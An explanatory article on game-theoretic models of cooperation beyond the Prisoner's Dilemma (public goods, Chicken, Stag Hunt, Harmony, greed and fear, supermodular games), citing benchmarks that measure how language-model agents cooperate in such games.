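# Models of cooperation for multi-agent systems beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma

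## What the Prisoner's Dilemma assumes

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what several parties choose. These parties, or agents, may be people, animals, firms or computer programs, and a multi-agent system is any collection of them acting in a shared environment. Economists, biologists and computer scientists use game theory to work out when cooperation can last, where cooperation means an action that benefits others but requires whoever takes it to give something up. For about seventy years, the usual starting point has been the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if neither does.

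Many joint tasks differ from the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two people can carry a piano that neither could move alone, and a single phone call is enough to bring the fire brigade. Cooperation can fail in these cases too, but for different reasons and with different remedies. Most of the vocabulary still comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the other games are easier to follow once its assumptions are clear.

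### One game in numbers

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and the payoff each player gets from every combination of actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) tells the story of two robbers held in separate cells. A prosecutor offers both the same deal. If only one confesses, he goes free and his confession convicts the other. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole, and if both stay silent, both get token sentences. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other robber, and confessing counts as defecting.

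T, the temptation, is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P is the punishment for mutual defection, and S is the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating with a defector. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that has language models play games of this kind, uses the payoffs below, which go to the player choosing the row.

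| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 2 | S = 0 |
| **Defect** | T = 3 | P = 1 |

A best reply is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. Defecting is the best reply here to a cooperator, since 3 beats 2, and to a defector, since 1 beats 0. This makes it a dominant action, one that is best whatever the others do. A player who has a dominant action can identify it from their own payoffs alone, without predicting what the other player will do.

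A Nash equilibrium is a choice for every player from which nobody gains by changing alone. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switched alone would drop from 1 to 0, while mutual cooperation is not, because either player could go from 2 to 3 by defecting. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement because it doubles both payoffs. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and it is also the only one of the four outcomes that allows a Pareto improvement.

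A player cannot do better than defecting by using a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose the other player cooperates with probability q. Cooperating then earns 2q on average, and defecting earns 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q. Defecting earns exactly one point more at every value of q, so a player who randomizes loses one point on average each time they cooperate.

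Decent people care about each other, and the payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma are supposed to include that concern as well as money. Suppose the entries in the table are dollars, and one player values each dollar the other receives as much as w dollars of her own. If cooperating costs her $1 and gives the other player $2, she cooperates whenever 2w > 1. Her payoffs then no longer have the order T > R > P > S, although the dollar amounts still do. The dilemma concerns what follows when the payoffs have that order even after any concern for others is included.

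### Donations and public goods

The payoffs in the table come from a donation game, in which each player decides whether to pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b, where b is larger than c. If both give, each gets b − c. If only one gives, the giver gets −c and the other gets b. If neither gives, both get 0. So T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner’s Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005) starts from this donation form, as does much of the biological literature. Setting b = 2 and c = 1, and adding one point to every entry so that none is negative, gives the table above.

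Defection is dominant here because a player's payoff is what the other sends minus what the player spends, and the player controls only the second part. Withholding the donation saves c whatever the other player does. Ordinary trade has the same form. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Bill has a blue cap and wants a red one, Rose has a red cap and wants a blue one, and each decides separately whether to hand over their cap. If each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2, the payoffs are again 3, 2, 1 and 0.

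Not every Prisoner's Dilemma is a donation game, though. In a donation game, defecting gains the same amount against a cooperator as against a defector, so T − R = P − S. Raising T from 3 to 3.5 keeps the order of the payoffs, but defecting then gains 1.5 against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector, so no fixed cost and benefit can produce these payoffs.

With more than two players, the standard extension is the linear public goods game. Each of n players holds one unit and either keeps it or puts it into a common pot. The units in the pot grow by a factor α, and all n players share the result equally, contributors or not. The factor lies between 1 and n. If k of the others contribute, a player who also contributes receives α(k + 1)/n, and a player who keeps the unit has 1 + αk/n. Keeping it is better by 1 − α/n, which is positive because α is smaller than n. Tewolde and colleagues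 use three players and α = 1.5:

| | No other contributes | One other contributes | Both others contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| **Keep** | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

Every unit in the pot returns 0.5 to each player, including the contributor. The contributor therefore loses half a unit and the other two players gain half a unit each, so the group gains half a unit overall. In equilibrium nobody contributes and each player ends up with 1, although each would have 1.5 if everyone contributed. With two players, the game reduces to a donation game with b = α/2 and c = 1 − α/2.

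### The assumptions behind dominance

The formula for the public goods game carries three assumptions, and defection is dominant only because of how they work together.

In the linear game, each contribution adds α to the pot, whether it is the first or the last, so a player can decide what to do by comparing α/n with 1, however many others contribute. Real public goods often aren't additive in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports an argument by Brennan and Brooks that the value of a good usually falls as more of it becomes available, so the temptation to hold back grows with the number of people already contributing. If the value falls steeply enough, a player may gain by making the first contribution alone but not by making the tenth, and then no action is dominant. Other goods are lumpy. For example, an election campaign's supporters get little benefit until it has a majority, at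 which point they get nearly all of it.

Each unit contributed must also return less than one unit to its contributor, which requires α < n. If α were 4 in a group of three, each unit would return 4/3 to its contributor, so contributing would be the dominant action and there would be no dilemma. With α fixed at 1.5, the contributor's own return falls from 0.5 in a group of three to 0.05 in a group of thirty. This is the usual explanation of why large groups find it harder to provide shared goods, but it depends on α staying constant as the group grows. If a lighthouse serves a thousand ships as well as it serves ten, each shipowner's return from it does not fall as the fleet grows.

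The even split matters because it keeps each player's return on a contributed unit below one. If one player in the group of three receives 80 per cent of the pot instead, a unit from that player returns 1.2. That player then contributes regardless of what the others do, while the other two, with 10 per cent each, have even less reason to contribute than before. A split can also favour those who do not cooperate. On a shared pasture, restraint by some herdsmen mostly benefits those who go on grazing, so the temptation to graze rises as more of the others hold back. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the total benefit may then peak well before everyone shows restraint, since an unused pasture feeds no cattle. More cooperation always makes the group better off in the linear game, but it may not in other games.

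A two-player Prisoner's Dilemma requires that each player do worse by cooperating than by defecting, whether the other player cooperates or defects. The two losses need not be equal. The other player's choice can change the size of the loss, but it cannot turn the loss into a gain.

### Playing again

In a single round, neither player can respond to what the other did. Now suppose that after each round, another follows with probability δ. The mathematics is the same if δ is instead a discount factor, the weight a player puts on a payoff one round later compared with the same payoff now.

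Consider a strategy known as grim trigger: cooperate until someone defects, then defect for ever. Two players who both follow it earn R in every round, which is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, or R/(1 − δ). A player who defects today gets T once and P from then on, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

For the numbers in the first table the threshold is 1/2, and in the donation game it is c/b. At δ = 0.8 a lasting partnership is worth 10 points and a betrayal 7. The threat is also credible, because once both players expect defection, defecting is the best reply. (One further condition usually comes with the repeated game, that 2R exceed T + S. Otherwise the players would do better by taking turns at exploiting each other than by cooperating throughout.)

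Repetition can sustain cooperation only if the players don't know which round is the last. If they know, they have no reason to cooperate in that round, hence none in the round before, and so on back to the first. Even with an uncertain ending, permanent defection remains an equilibrium however high δ is, alongside many others with intermediate amounts of cooperation. Each player's best action now depends on what they expect the other to do, whereas in the one-shot game defection is best whatever the other does.

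Tewolde and colleagues tested both versions on six language-model agents from 2024 and 2025, in four games that included the two above. They rescaled payoffs so that 0 meant everyone defected and 1 meant everyone cooperated. In single rounds the agents averaged 0.07, and only the oldest model, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. When the same partners met repeatedly at δ = 0.8, the average rose to 0.59. The researchers had told every agent to maximize its own points, so the one-shot result is best read as evidence that the models can find a dominant action, and is only weak evidence of how they would behave under other instructions.

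### When successful strategies spread

Equilibrium reasoning supposes players who calculate. Biologists wanted a version for organisms that do not, and the standard tool is the replicator equation. If x is the share of cooperators in a large population, F their average payoff and A the average payoff of the whole population, then

dx/dt = x(F − A).

A type's share grows when the type does better than average and shrinks when it does worse, at a rate proportional to the difference. This may happen through reproduction or through people copying whoever seems to be doing well.

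Hauert's *Mathematical Models of Cooperation* works this out for the donation game with random pairing. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x and earns bx − c on average, while a defector earns bx. The population average is (b − c)x, and the equation becomes dx/dt = −cx(1 − x), which is negative whenever both types are present. The share of cooperators therefore falls toward zero from any mixed starting point, and the average payoff falls with it. Defectors always earn c more than cooperators, the same margin that made defection dominant for a calculating player.

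The equation increases the share of strategies that earn more, whether they cooperate or defect. Tewolde and colleagues applied a discrete version of it to their six agents, starting with equal shares of the population. In the one-shot games, the population's average payoff fell from 0.07 to 0.02 as the more cooperative agents disappeared. In the repeated games, it rose from 0.59 to 0.99.

### How it became the standard, and where it fits badly

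Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, devised the game in 1950 to challenge the idea that Nash equilibria are the natural solutions of games. They had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, and the players did not settle into constant defection. John Nash replied that a hundred linked rounds are not the same as one isolated round. Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists. *Some Experimental Games* (Flood, 1958) reports six experiments and analyses comparing the theory with how people play and bargain.

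The game's appeal was partly practical. In *2 × 2 games played once*, Guyer and Rapoport attribute the popularity of experimental games to their simplicity, which gives social scientists a well-defined task that subjects can learn quickly. A bibliography from 1972 already listed about 1,000 items. In *The evolution of cooperation*, Axelrod and Hamilton (1981) took the repeated game into biology, combining a model of evolutionary stability with the results of a computer tournament to show how reciprocity could get started in an uncooperative population and survive there. The game was also the hardest case for cooperation, so anything that produced cooperation where defection was dominant seemed bound to matter elsewhere.

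Hauert writes that the Prisoner's Dilemma has "surprisingly little support" from evidence in biological systems, given how much theoretical work it has attracted. Some meerkats, for example, stand guard while the others forage. A guard that spots a predator gets a head start on reaching shelter, so part of the benefit is private, and how much the animal loses by guarding depends on how hungry it is. For a well-fed meerkat, the private benefit could exceed the loss, which would make guarding worthwhile even if no other animal did it. Hauert claims that it remains largely unresolved whether this and the other textbook examples, from musk oxen to yeast, are Prisoner's Dilemmas. He does not claim to have shown that they aren't. Settling the question would require measuring what an individual gains by cooperating when others do and when they do not, which cannot be inferred just from seeing that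 some animals shirk.

The economists Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore object on different grounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they regard the game as a poor model of the problem of cooperation because cooperation is not an equilibrium in it. If the payoffs really have that order and the players meet only once, there is nothing to solve. When people do cooperate, either the interaction had a different structure from the start or something changed it, and the interesting work is finding out which. This seems right, though the one-shot game is still a useful baseline for testing whether a proposed remedy has any effect.

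The choice of model affects which ways of encouraging cooperation look promising. In simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma, placing players on a grid where they meet only their neighbours lets cooperators survive in clusters. In Chicken, by contrast, cooperating is the best reply to a defector. Doebeli and Hauert, who call this the Snowdrift game, argue that it may apply widely in nature. They warn that mechanisms which favour cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma do not always do so in Chicken.

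## When defection stops being dominant

Whether a joint task is a Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or something else depends on what players get back from their own contributions. Suppose every player either contributes, at a cost c, or holds back, and let B(i) be the benefit each player enjoys when i players contribute. If k of the others contribute, a player who joins them gets B(k + 1) − c, and a player who holds back gets B(k). So contributing pays when

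B(k + 1) − B(k) > c.

The left side is the marginal benefit, which is how much one more contribution raises the contributor's own benefit. The comparison excludes the contribution's effect on other players. In the linear public goods game, the marginal benefit is the same at every k, so one action is dominant. If the marginal benefit changes with k, the best action may also depend on k.

Peña and Nöldeke (2023), in *Cooperative dilemmas with binary actions and multiple players*, sort games by how the result of this comparison changes as k rises. Contributing never pays in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken it pays only when few others contribute, and in a Stag Hunt only when many do. The remaining case, where contributing always pays, is the Harmony game. (If contributors share the work, as two drivers digging out the same snowdrift do, c becomes the cost to each of k + 1 contributors, and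 the rule otherwise stands.)

### Four games from one cost

With two players, there are only two marginal benefits to compare with the cost: B(1) − B(0) if the other player holds back, and B(2) − B(1) if the other contributes. In the table below, c = 2 and B(0) = 0, so the payoffs are T = B(1), R = B(2) − 2, P = 0 and S = B(1) − 2.

| B(1), B(2) | First contribution adds | Second contribution adds | T | R | P | S | Game |
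|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 3, 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Harmony |
| 3, 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Chicken |
| 1, 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 | Stag Hunt |

In the Chicken row the contributions are substitutes, meaning that each is worth less to a player when the other player also contributes. In the Stag Hunt row they are complements, so each is worth more. A player's best action depends on the partner's only when the cost of contributing falls between the marginal benefits of the first and second contributions, so complements can also produce a Prisoner's Dilemma. For example, if each player gets a benefit of 1 from one contribution and 2.5 from two, the second contribution adds more than the first (1.5 against 1), but neither covers the cost of 2.

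Archetti and Scheuring (2011), in *Game theory of public goods in one-shot social dilemmas without assortment*, derive the same four games from the same two comparisons and stress that the practical problem differs between games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the problem is how to escape the only equilibrium. In Chicken, some cooperation survives unaided, and the problem is how to get more of it. In the Stag Hunt, a good equilibrium already exists, and the problem is how to reach it from a bad one.

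### Greed and fear

Social scientists describe the same cases with two payoff differences, which they call greed (T − R) and fear (P − S). If greed is positive, a player gains by defecting on a cooperator. If fear is positive, a player who expects the other to defect does better by defecting too. The names refer only to payoffs, so they also apply to a program with no emotions. Greed equals the cost of contributing, c, minus the benefit the second contribution adds, and fear equals c minus the benefit the first one adds.

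| | No fear (S > P) | Fear (P > S) |
|---|---|---|
| **No greed (R > T)** | Harmony | Stag Hunt |
| **Greed (T > R)** | Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma |

Separating the two helps predict what a remedy will do. Suppose an outside party refunds 1.2 of the cost to anyone who contributes alone. In the Stag Hunt from the first table, S rises from −1 to 0.2, fear disappears, and cooperation becomes dominant. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, S rises from −0.5 to 0.7, but T still exceeds R, so the refund only turns the game into Chicken.

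The effect of a larger benefit on greed and fear also depends on the game. In a donation game, both equal c however large b is, because the donor gets none of the donation back. A contributor to a shared pot gets some of the contribution back, so a large enough benefit removes both greed and fear. *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* (2026) compares the two games in groups and calls the donation game the stronger dilemma for this reason.

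Researchers who train learning agents often include greed and fear in their definition of a social dilemma. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) and *Fairness over Equality* (2026) both require at least one of the two, along with 2R > T + S, a condition usually imposed on the repeated game. The Chicken row above narrowly fails this condition because 2R and T + S both equal 4. The second contribution adds 1 to each player's benefit, 2 in total, and costs 2. If B(2) were 3.8, the payoffs would still have the order of Chicken, but the pair would earn more in total with one contributor than with two.

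Peña and Nöldeke include games in which full cooperation is too much, and treat how much cooperation is best for the group as a separate question. They prove that in Chicken, with any number of players, the stable equilibrium has less cooperation than would be best on average, even when full cooperation would be too much.

### Synergy and discounting in larger groups

A group of N players has N marginal benefits to compare with the cost. Hauert, Michor and colleagues (2006), in *Synergy and discounting of cooperation in social dilemmas*, describe all of them with one extra number, w. The first contributor creates a benefit b, which all N members share equally, the contributor included. The second contributor adds bw, the third bw², and so on. With k contributors in the group,

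a defector gets (b/N)(1 + w + w² + … + w^(k−1)),

and a contributor gets the same amount minus c.

When w = 1, this is the linear public goods game. When w is below 1, each contribution is worth less than the one before. Hauert and colleagues call this discounting, which is unrelated to the discounting of future payoffs in repeated games. Their example is yeast cells that secrete an enzyme to release food from their surroundings. The first producer may save the others from starving, while later ones add food that full cells cannot use. When w is above 1, there is synergy, as in reactions whose rate rises more than proportionally with the amount of enzyme.

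If k others contribute, one more contribution returns (b/N)w^k to the player who makes it. The player gains by contributing when w^k > cN/b. Because w^k is monotonic in k, it is enough to check k = 0, where w^k is 1, and k = N − 1, where everyone else contributes.

| Position of cN/b | Game |
|---|---|
| Above both 1 and w^(N−1) | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Below both 1 and w^(N−1) | Harmony |
| Below 1 but above w^(N−1) | Chicken |
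| Above 1 but below w^(N−1) | Stag Hunt |

Players often have to decide without knowing k. Suppose a group forms at random from a large population in which a share x contributes. Each of the other N − 1 members multiplies the marginal benefit by w with probability x and leaves it alone otherwise, so the average of w^k is (1 − x + wx)^(N−1). Contributing and holding back pay equally well when this average equals cN/b, which happens at

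x* = [1 − (cN/b)^(1/(N−1))] / (1 − w).

If x* lies between 0 and 1, it is an interior equilibrium with both contributors and defectors. The value of w determines whether this mixture lasts.

With N = 4, c = 1, b = 3 and w = 1.2, the four marginal benefits are 0.75, 0.90, 1.08 and 1.30, so a player gains by contributing only if at least two others do. The ratio cN/b is 1.33, which lies between 1 and 1.2³ = 1.73, and the tipping point x* is about 0.50. If 60 per cent of the population contributes, a contribution returns 1.05 on average and contributors increase. At 40 per cent, it returns 0.94 and contributors die out.

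With b = 6 and w = 0.5, the marginal benefits are 1.50, 0.75, 0.38 and 0.19, so a player gains by contributing only if nobody else does. Now cN/b is 0.67, between 0.125 and 1, and x* is about 0.25. This mixture is stable because contributing is the better choice when the share of contributors is below x* and the worse choice when it is above. The average payoff at equilibrium is 1, compared with 1.81 if all four members contributed. The group's total payoff is highest with three contributors, at 7.5, and falls to 7.25 with four.

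Group size can change the game even if the task stays the same. With b = 6, w = 0.5 and c = 1, a pair of players is in a Harmony game, since the two contributions return 3 and 1.5. Groups of three to five are in Chicken. In a group of seven, even the first contribution returns only 0.86, so defection is dominant. Hauert and colleagues conclude that larger groups generally favour defection, though synergy can complicate this. With b = 3 and w = 1.2, the tipping point rises from 0.50 in a group of four to 0.74 in a group of six, but falls back to 0.53 in a group of twenty. In the group of twenty, the last contribution is worth about 32 times as much as the first, and few real tasks would have returns that keep growing at that rate.

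*Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (2026) still uses this benefit function and finds its thresholds at the same two comparisons. The function's single parameter keeps the algebra manageable, but it also forces the marginal benefits to either rise throughout or fall throughout.

### Why there can be several equilibria

The benefits of many public goods rise slowly at first, then quickly, and finally level off as contributions increase. Archetti and Scheuring give examples from enzyme production, cooperative hunting and communal breeding, and say they know of no linear public good outside laboratory experiments with people. That is weaker evidence than a survey of measured benefit curves would be, but they also point out that an enzyme's effect usually levels off as its concentration rises, which is a good reason to doubt that linear benefits are common.

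A threshold is the simplest curve of this kind. Suppose three players can each contribute at a cost of 9, and if at least two do, all three receive a benefit worth 50. The marginal benefits are 0, 50 and 0. Contributing pays only when exactly one of the other two contributes, because the contribution then decides whether the group succeeds. If each of the others contributes with probability x, this happens with probability 2x(1 − x), so contributing pays on average when

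2x(1 − x) × 50 > 9.

The two sides are equal at x = 0.1 and x = 0.9. If x starts below 0.1, contributors disappear. If it starts between 0.1 and 1, it moves to 0.9 and stays there, because above 0.9 a contribution is too often unnecessary. The game has a tipping point at 0.1, as in a Stag Hunt, and a stable mixture at 0.9, as in Chicken.

For a general benefit b and cost c, the two mixtures are at ½ ± ½√(1 − 2c/b), a result that Archetti and Scheuring take from Bach and colleagues. As the cost rises toward 25, the two mixtures move closer together, and above 25 neither exists and contributions stop. Lowering the cost back to 9 doesn't restore contributions, because a population with no contributors is below the tipping point.

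Peña and Nöldeke bound the number of equilibria by listing the marginal benefit minus the cost for each k and counting the sign changes. If players randomize independently, the average gain from contributing changes sign that many times as x rises, or an even number fewer. In the threshold game with a cost of 9, the list is −9, +41, −9, which has two sign changes, and there are two interior equilibria. With a cost of 26, the list is −26, +24, −26, which also has two sign changes, but the average gain is negative at every x. At this cost, a player would contribute if they knew that exactly one other was contributing, but not if they had to guess.

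A list of N numbers can change sign at most N − 1 times, so a group of N can have up to N − 1 interior equilibria, which alternate between stable and unstable. Hauert and colleagues reach the same limit by another route and also show that an oddly shaped benefit curve isn't necessary. They let defectors compete with one another for the benefit, so the payoff from defecting falls as defectors become more common. A stable mixture can then exist under discounting even when the first contribution returns less than its cost, which is impossible in their basic model.

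### Split, shared whole, or held by one

B(i) is what each player receives, which depends on both how much the group produces and how it can be shared. Hunters who divide a carcass each get a fraction of it. Economists call such a benefit rival, because one person's use leaves less for the others. An alarm call is non-rival, because every animal in earshot gets the whole warning. Some benefits, such as a single vacant post, can go to only one party.

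Hauert and colleagues divide the benefit b by N, whereas every player in the threshold game above receives the full 50. The next table compares these two rules in both four-player examples, with c = 1.

| Benefit | Marginal benefits if split | Result | Marginal benefits if enjoyed whole | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 3, w = 1.2 | 0.75, 0.90, 1.08, 1.30 | Stag Hunt, tipping point 0.50 | 3, 3.6, 4.32, 5.18 | Harmony |
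| b = 6, w = 0.5 | 1.5, 0.75, 0.38, 0.19 | Chicken, 25% contribute | 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 | Chicken, 90% contribute |

In the Stag Hunt example, the coordination problem disappears. The other example is still Chicken, but contributing is now the better choice unless all three of the others contribute. The change is just as large in the linear game with three players and a factor α of 1.5, where contributing would be dominant if each player received the full 1.5 instead of a third of it.

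As with the lighthouse, group size matters much less when everyone receives the full benefit. With b = 6 and w = 0.5, forty players who split the benefit are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because even the first contribution returns only 0.15 to the contributor. If each player receives the full benefit, each of the first three contributions still returns more to the contributor than they put in. The rule that contributing is dominant only if α exceeds group size therefore applies only to benefits that the group splits. Archetti and Scheuring point out that researchers call both cases "public goods games", so it is worth checking whether a published model divides the benefit by N before comparing its thresholds with another's.

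If a prize is indivisible, so that only one player can hold it, the players may have no common B(i). Suppose one of four players will receive the benefit with b = 6 and w = 0.5. If an even lottery picks the holder after everyone has chosen, and the players care only about averages, each expects a quarter of the prize and the game is the same as if they split it. If everyone knows the holder in advance, the holder's marginal benefits are 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 and everyone else's are zero, so only the holder contributes. No single label fits this game because the holder and the other players have different incentives. Taking turns as holder could still even out the gains over time.

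### Counting the two-by-two games

The four games are a small subset of the possible games between two players with two actions each. Suppose each player ranks the four possible outcomes from worst to best, without ties. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 rankings for each player and 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of rankings. Swapping the names of a player's two actions doesn't change the game. Since the two players' actions can be labeled in four ways, each game appears four times among the pairs, which leaves 576/4 = 144 distinct games.

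Twelve of the 144 games are symmetric, meaning that with suitable labels both players face the same payoffs. The other 132 form 66 pairs that differ only in which player is which. Treating the players as interchangeable gives 12 + 66 = 78 games, the number in Rapoport and Guyer's 1966 taxonomy. Goforth and Robinson later arranged all 144 in a twelve-by-twelve grid, with similar games next to each other, as *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) recounts. If players may be indifferent between outcomes, the count rises from 78 to 726, according to *Visualizing 2x2 Normal-Form Games* (2024).

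*TMGBench* (2024), a test of strategic reasoning in language models, uses all 144 games. Of these, 108 have exactly one equilibrium in which neither player randomizes, 18 have two, and 18 have none.

The four payoffs T, R, P and S have 24 possible orders, but renaming both players' actions swaps R with P and T with S, so there are only 12 distinct symmetric games. The chart of greed and fear sorts all 24 orders into four boxes, but its labels fit only if "cooperation" is a sensible name for one of the actions. Peña and Nöldeke require that both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and that each is always better off when the other cooperates. Only five of the 24 orders meet both conditions, and they correspond to the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, the Stag Hunt and two versions of Harmony.

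Battle of the Sexes fails the test. Two friends want to spend the evening together, but one prefers a concert and the other a film. Going together is worth 3 to the friend who gets their favourite and 2 to the other. Going alone to one's own favourite is worth 1, and going alone to the other event is worth 0. If giving way counts as cooperating, then T = 3, S = 2, P = 1 and R = 0. Mutual cooperation is the worst outcome, with each friend alone at the event they like less, so the game is not Chicken even though greed is present and fear is absent. The game also fails if insisting counts as cooperating, because then R = 1 and S = 3, and a cooperator would rather the other defected. The friends disagree about which event to attend together, and neither event is the selfish choice.

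In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) use six of the twelve symmetric games to test how language models behave in high-stakas situations, including Battle of the Sexes and No Conflict, a game in which cooperation is dominant. To build the test, they had GPT-5.1 match entries in a repository of AI risks to the six games. It judged that 604 of the 1,612 entries involved several strategic actors, and it assigned each of these to three games on average. The average is partly a result of their instructions, which asked for inclusive matching. But a short description of a conflict also rarely gives each side's payoff for every combination of choices, which is needed to identify the game.

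### Is it still a dilemma when cooperation is dominant?

Researchers disagree about whether the Harmony game is a social dilemma. Hauert and colleagues include it, following a definition by Dawes under which a group of cooperators does better than a group of defectors, but defectors do better than cooperators in any mixed group. The payoffs in the Harmony row of the first table meet both conditions. Mutual cooperation gives each player 4 and mutual defection gives each 0. If only one player cooperates, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 1. Hauert and colleagues acknowledge that the dilemma is "completely relaxed" in this game.

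Peña and Nöldeke do not count the Harmony game as a social dilemma. Their definition requires a stable equilibrium that differs from what would be best for the group, and in a Harmony game the two coincide. Archetti and Scheuring also say there is no dilemma when cooperation dominates. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) takes the same view of a linear public goods game whose multiplier exceeds the size of the group, and *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) labels games with neither greed nor fear "no dilemma". *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025) extends Peña and Nöldeke's framework to arguments between people and counts the same three dilemmas among two-by-two games.

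With more than two players, researchers also disagree about what counts as cooperation. *Drivers of cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks* (2025) notes that several definitions are in use. In an example from Peña and Nöldeke, three people vote between two options. Those who voted for the winning option get 3 if it is the first and 2 if it is the second, and anyone who voted for the losing option gets nothing. When the other two voters are split and the third switches to the first option, one of them gains 3 and the other loses 2. Peña and Nöldeke count the switch as cooperative because the others gain 1 in total, but a stricter definition that required the switch to harm nobody would not.

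The dispute over Harmony is about which payoffs to compare. When one agent defects and the other contributes, the defector gets 3 and its partner gets 1, but the defector would have got 4 by contributing. An agent that wants the highest payoff for itself has no reason to defect, no matter how far ahead of its partner it would finish. In Cobben and colleagues' tests, 15 language models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, chose the best action for the group in almost every No Conflict scenario, compared with 47 per cent of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

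Earning more than the partner can matter when strategies spread by imitation or reproduction. If the two players are the whole population and the lower earner copies the higher one, the contributor, who earns 1, copies the defector, who earns 3, and both end up with 0. Archetti and Scheuring report more generally that cooperation is always at a disadvantage in a small enough population, most clearly when the whole population is a single group. Peña and Nöldeke's definition is more useful for agents choosing among their own options, since such agents need no help to cooperate in a Harmony game. Dawes's definition is more informative where agents copy or replace their rivals within a small group.

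## Complementary actions and the Stag Hunt

In a Stag Hunt there is fear but no greed. Both players prefer mutual cooperation to any other outcome, but cooperation can still fail because each needs enough confidence that the other will cooperate. The name comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, which Long (2019) quotes in *Escaping the State of Nature*. A party of hunters can catch a deer only if every man stays at his post, but a man who sees a hare run past will leave to chase it. The philosopher Brian Skyrms thinks the Stag Hunt is a better model of the social contract than the Prisoner's Dilemma.

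The payoffs below are the row player's in a game between two hunters. Hunting stag counts as cooperating. A hare hunter does slightly better if the partner hunts stag, since the two then don't compete for hares.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | R = 4 | S = 0 |
| **Hunt hare** | T = 3 | P = 2 |

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

The game has two equilibria in which neither hunter randomizes. If both hunt stag, switching alone lowers a hunter's payoff from 4 to 3. If both hunt hare, it lowers the payoff from 2 to 0.

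Suppose the partner hunts stag with probability p. Hunting stag then earns 4p on average, and hunting hare earns 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Stag is the better choice only when p is above 2/3. At exactly 2/3, the two choices have the same expected payoff, which gives a third, unstable equilibrium in mixed strategies.

The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant, meaning that it gives every player more than the hare equilibrium does. The hare equilibrium is risk-dominant, because hare earns more on average than stag (2.5 versus 2) against a partner who is equally likely to pick either action.

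The tipping point of 2/3 comes from two losses. A hunter who chooses stag when the partner chooses hare loses 2 (P − S), and a hunter who chooses hare when the partner chooses stag loses 1 (R − T). The tipping point is the first loss divided by the sum of both, 2/(2 + 1). If the stag were worth 6 to each hunter instead of 4, the tipping point would fall to 2/5 and stag would be risk-dominant too. Cutting T from 3 to 1 would have the same effect, because the tipping point depends on R and T only through their difference.

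Hunters who understand the game can still be unsure what to do, because each needs to be more than two-thirds confident that the other will hunt stag and knows that the other needs the same confidence. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, calls this strategic uncertainty. He points out that most refinements of Nash equilibrium only test whether players would stick to an equilibrium they already expect, and both equilibria here pass that test. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's general theory of equilibrium selection does choose between them, giving priority to payoff dominance.

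### Complements in general

Hunting stag gains −2 compared with hunting hare when the partner hunts hare, and +1 when the partner hunts stag. The gain rises with the partner's action, and this is what makes the two actions complements. The general definition assumes that each player's actions have an order from low to high. A payoff function u has increasing differences if, for any two of a player's own actions x > x′, the difference

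u(x, y) − u(x′, y)

never falls as the other players' actions y rise. A game in which this holds for every player is supermodular. (If an action has several components, such as price and advertising, raising one component must also never reduce the gain from raising another.)

Donald Topkis showed in 1979 that in supermodular games whose actions vary continuously within fixed limits, each player's best reply rises with the other players' actions, and there is always a highest and a lowest pure equilibrium (one in which nobody randomizes). Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, proved that these two equilibria bound nearly all other game-theoretic predictions, including mixed equilibria and correlated equilibria, in which players follow recommendations from a shared signal. The two equilibria also bound players'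 long-run behavior if they learn adaptively, for instance by best-replying to the last round or to the average of past rounds.

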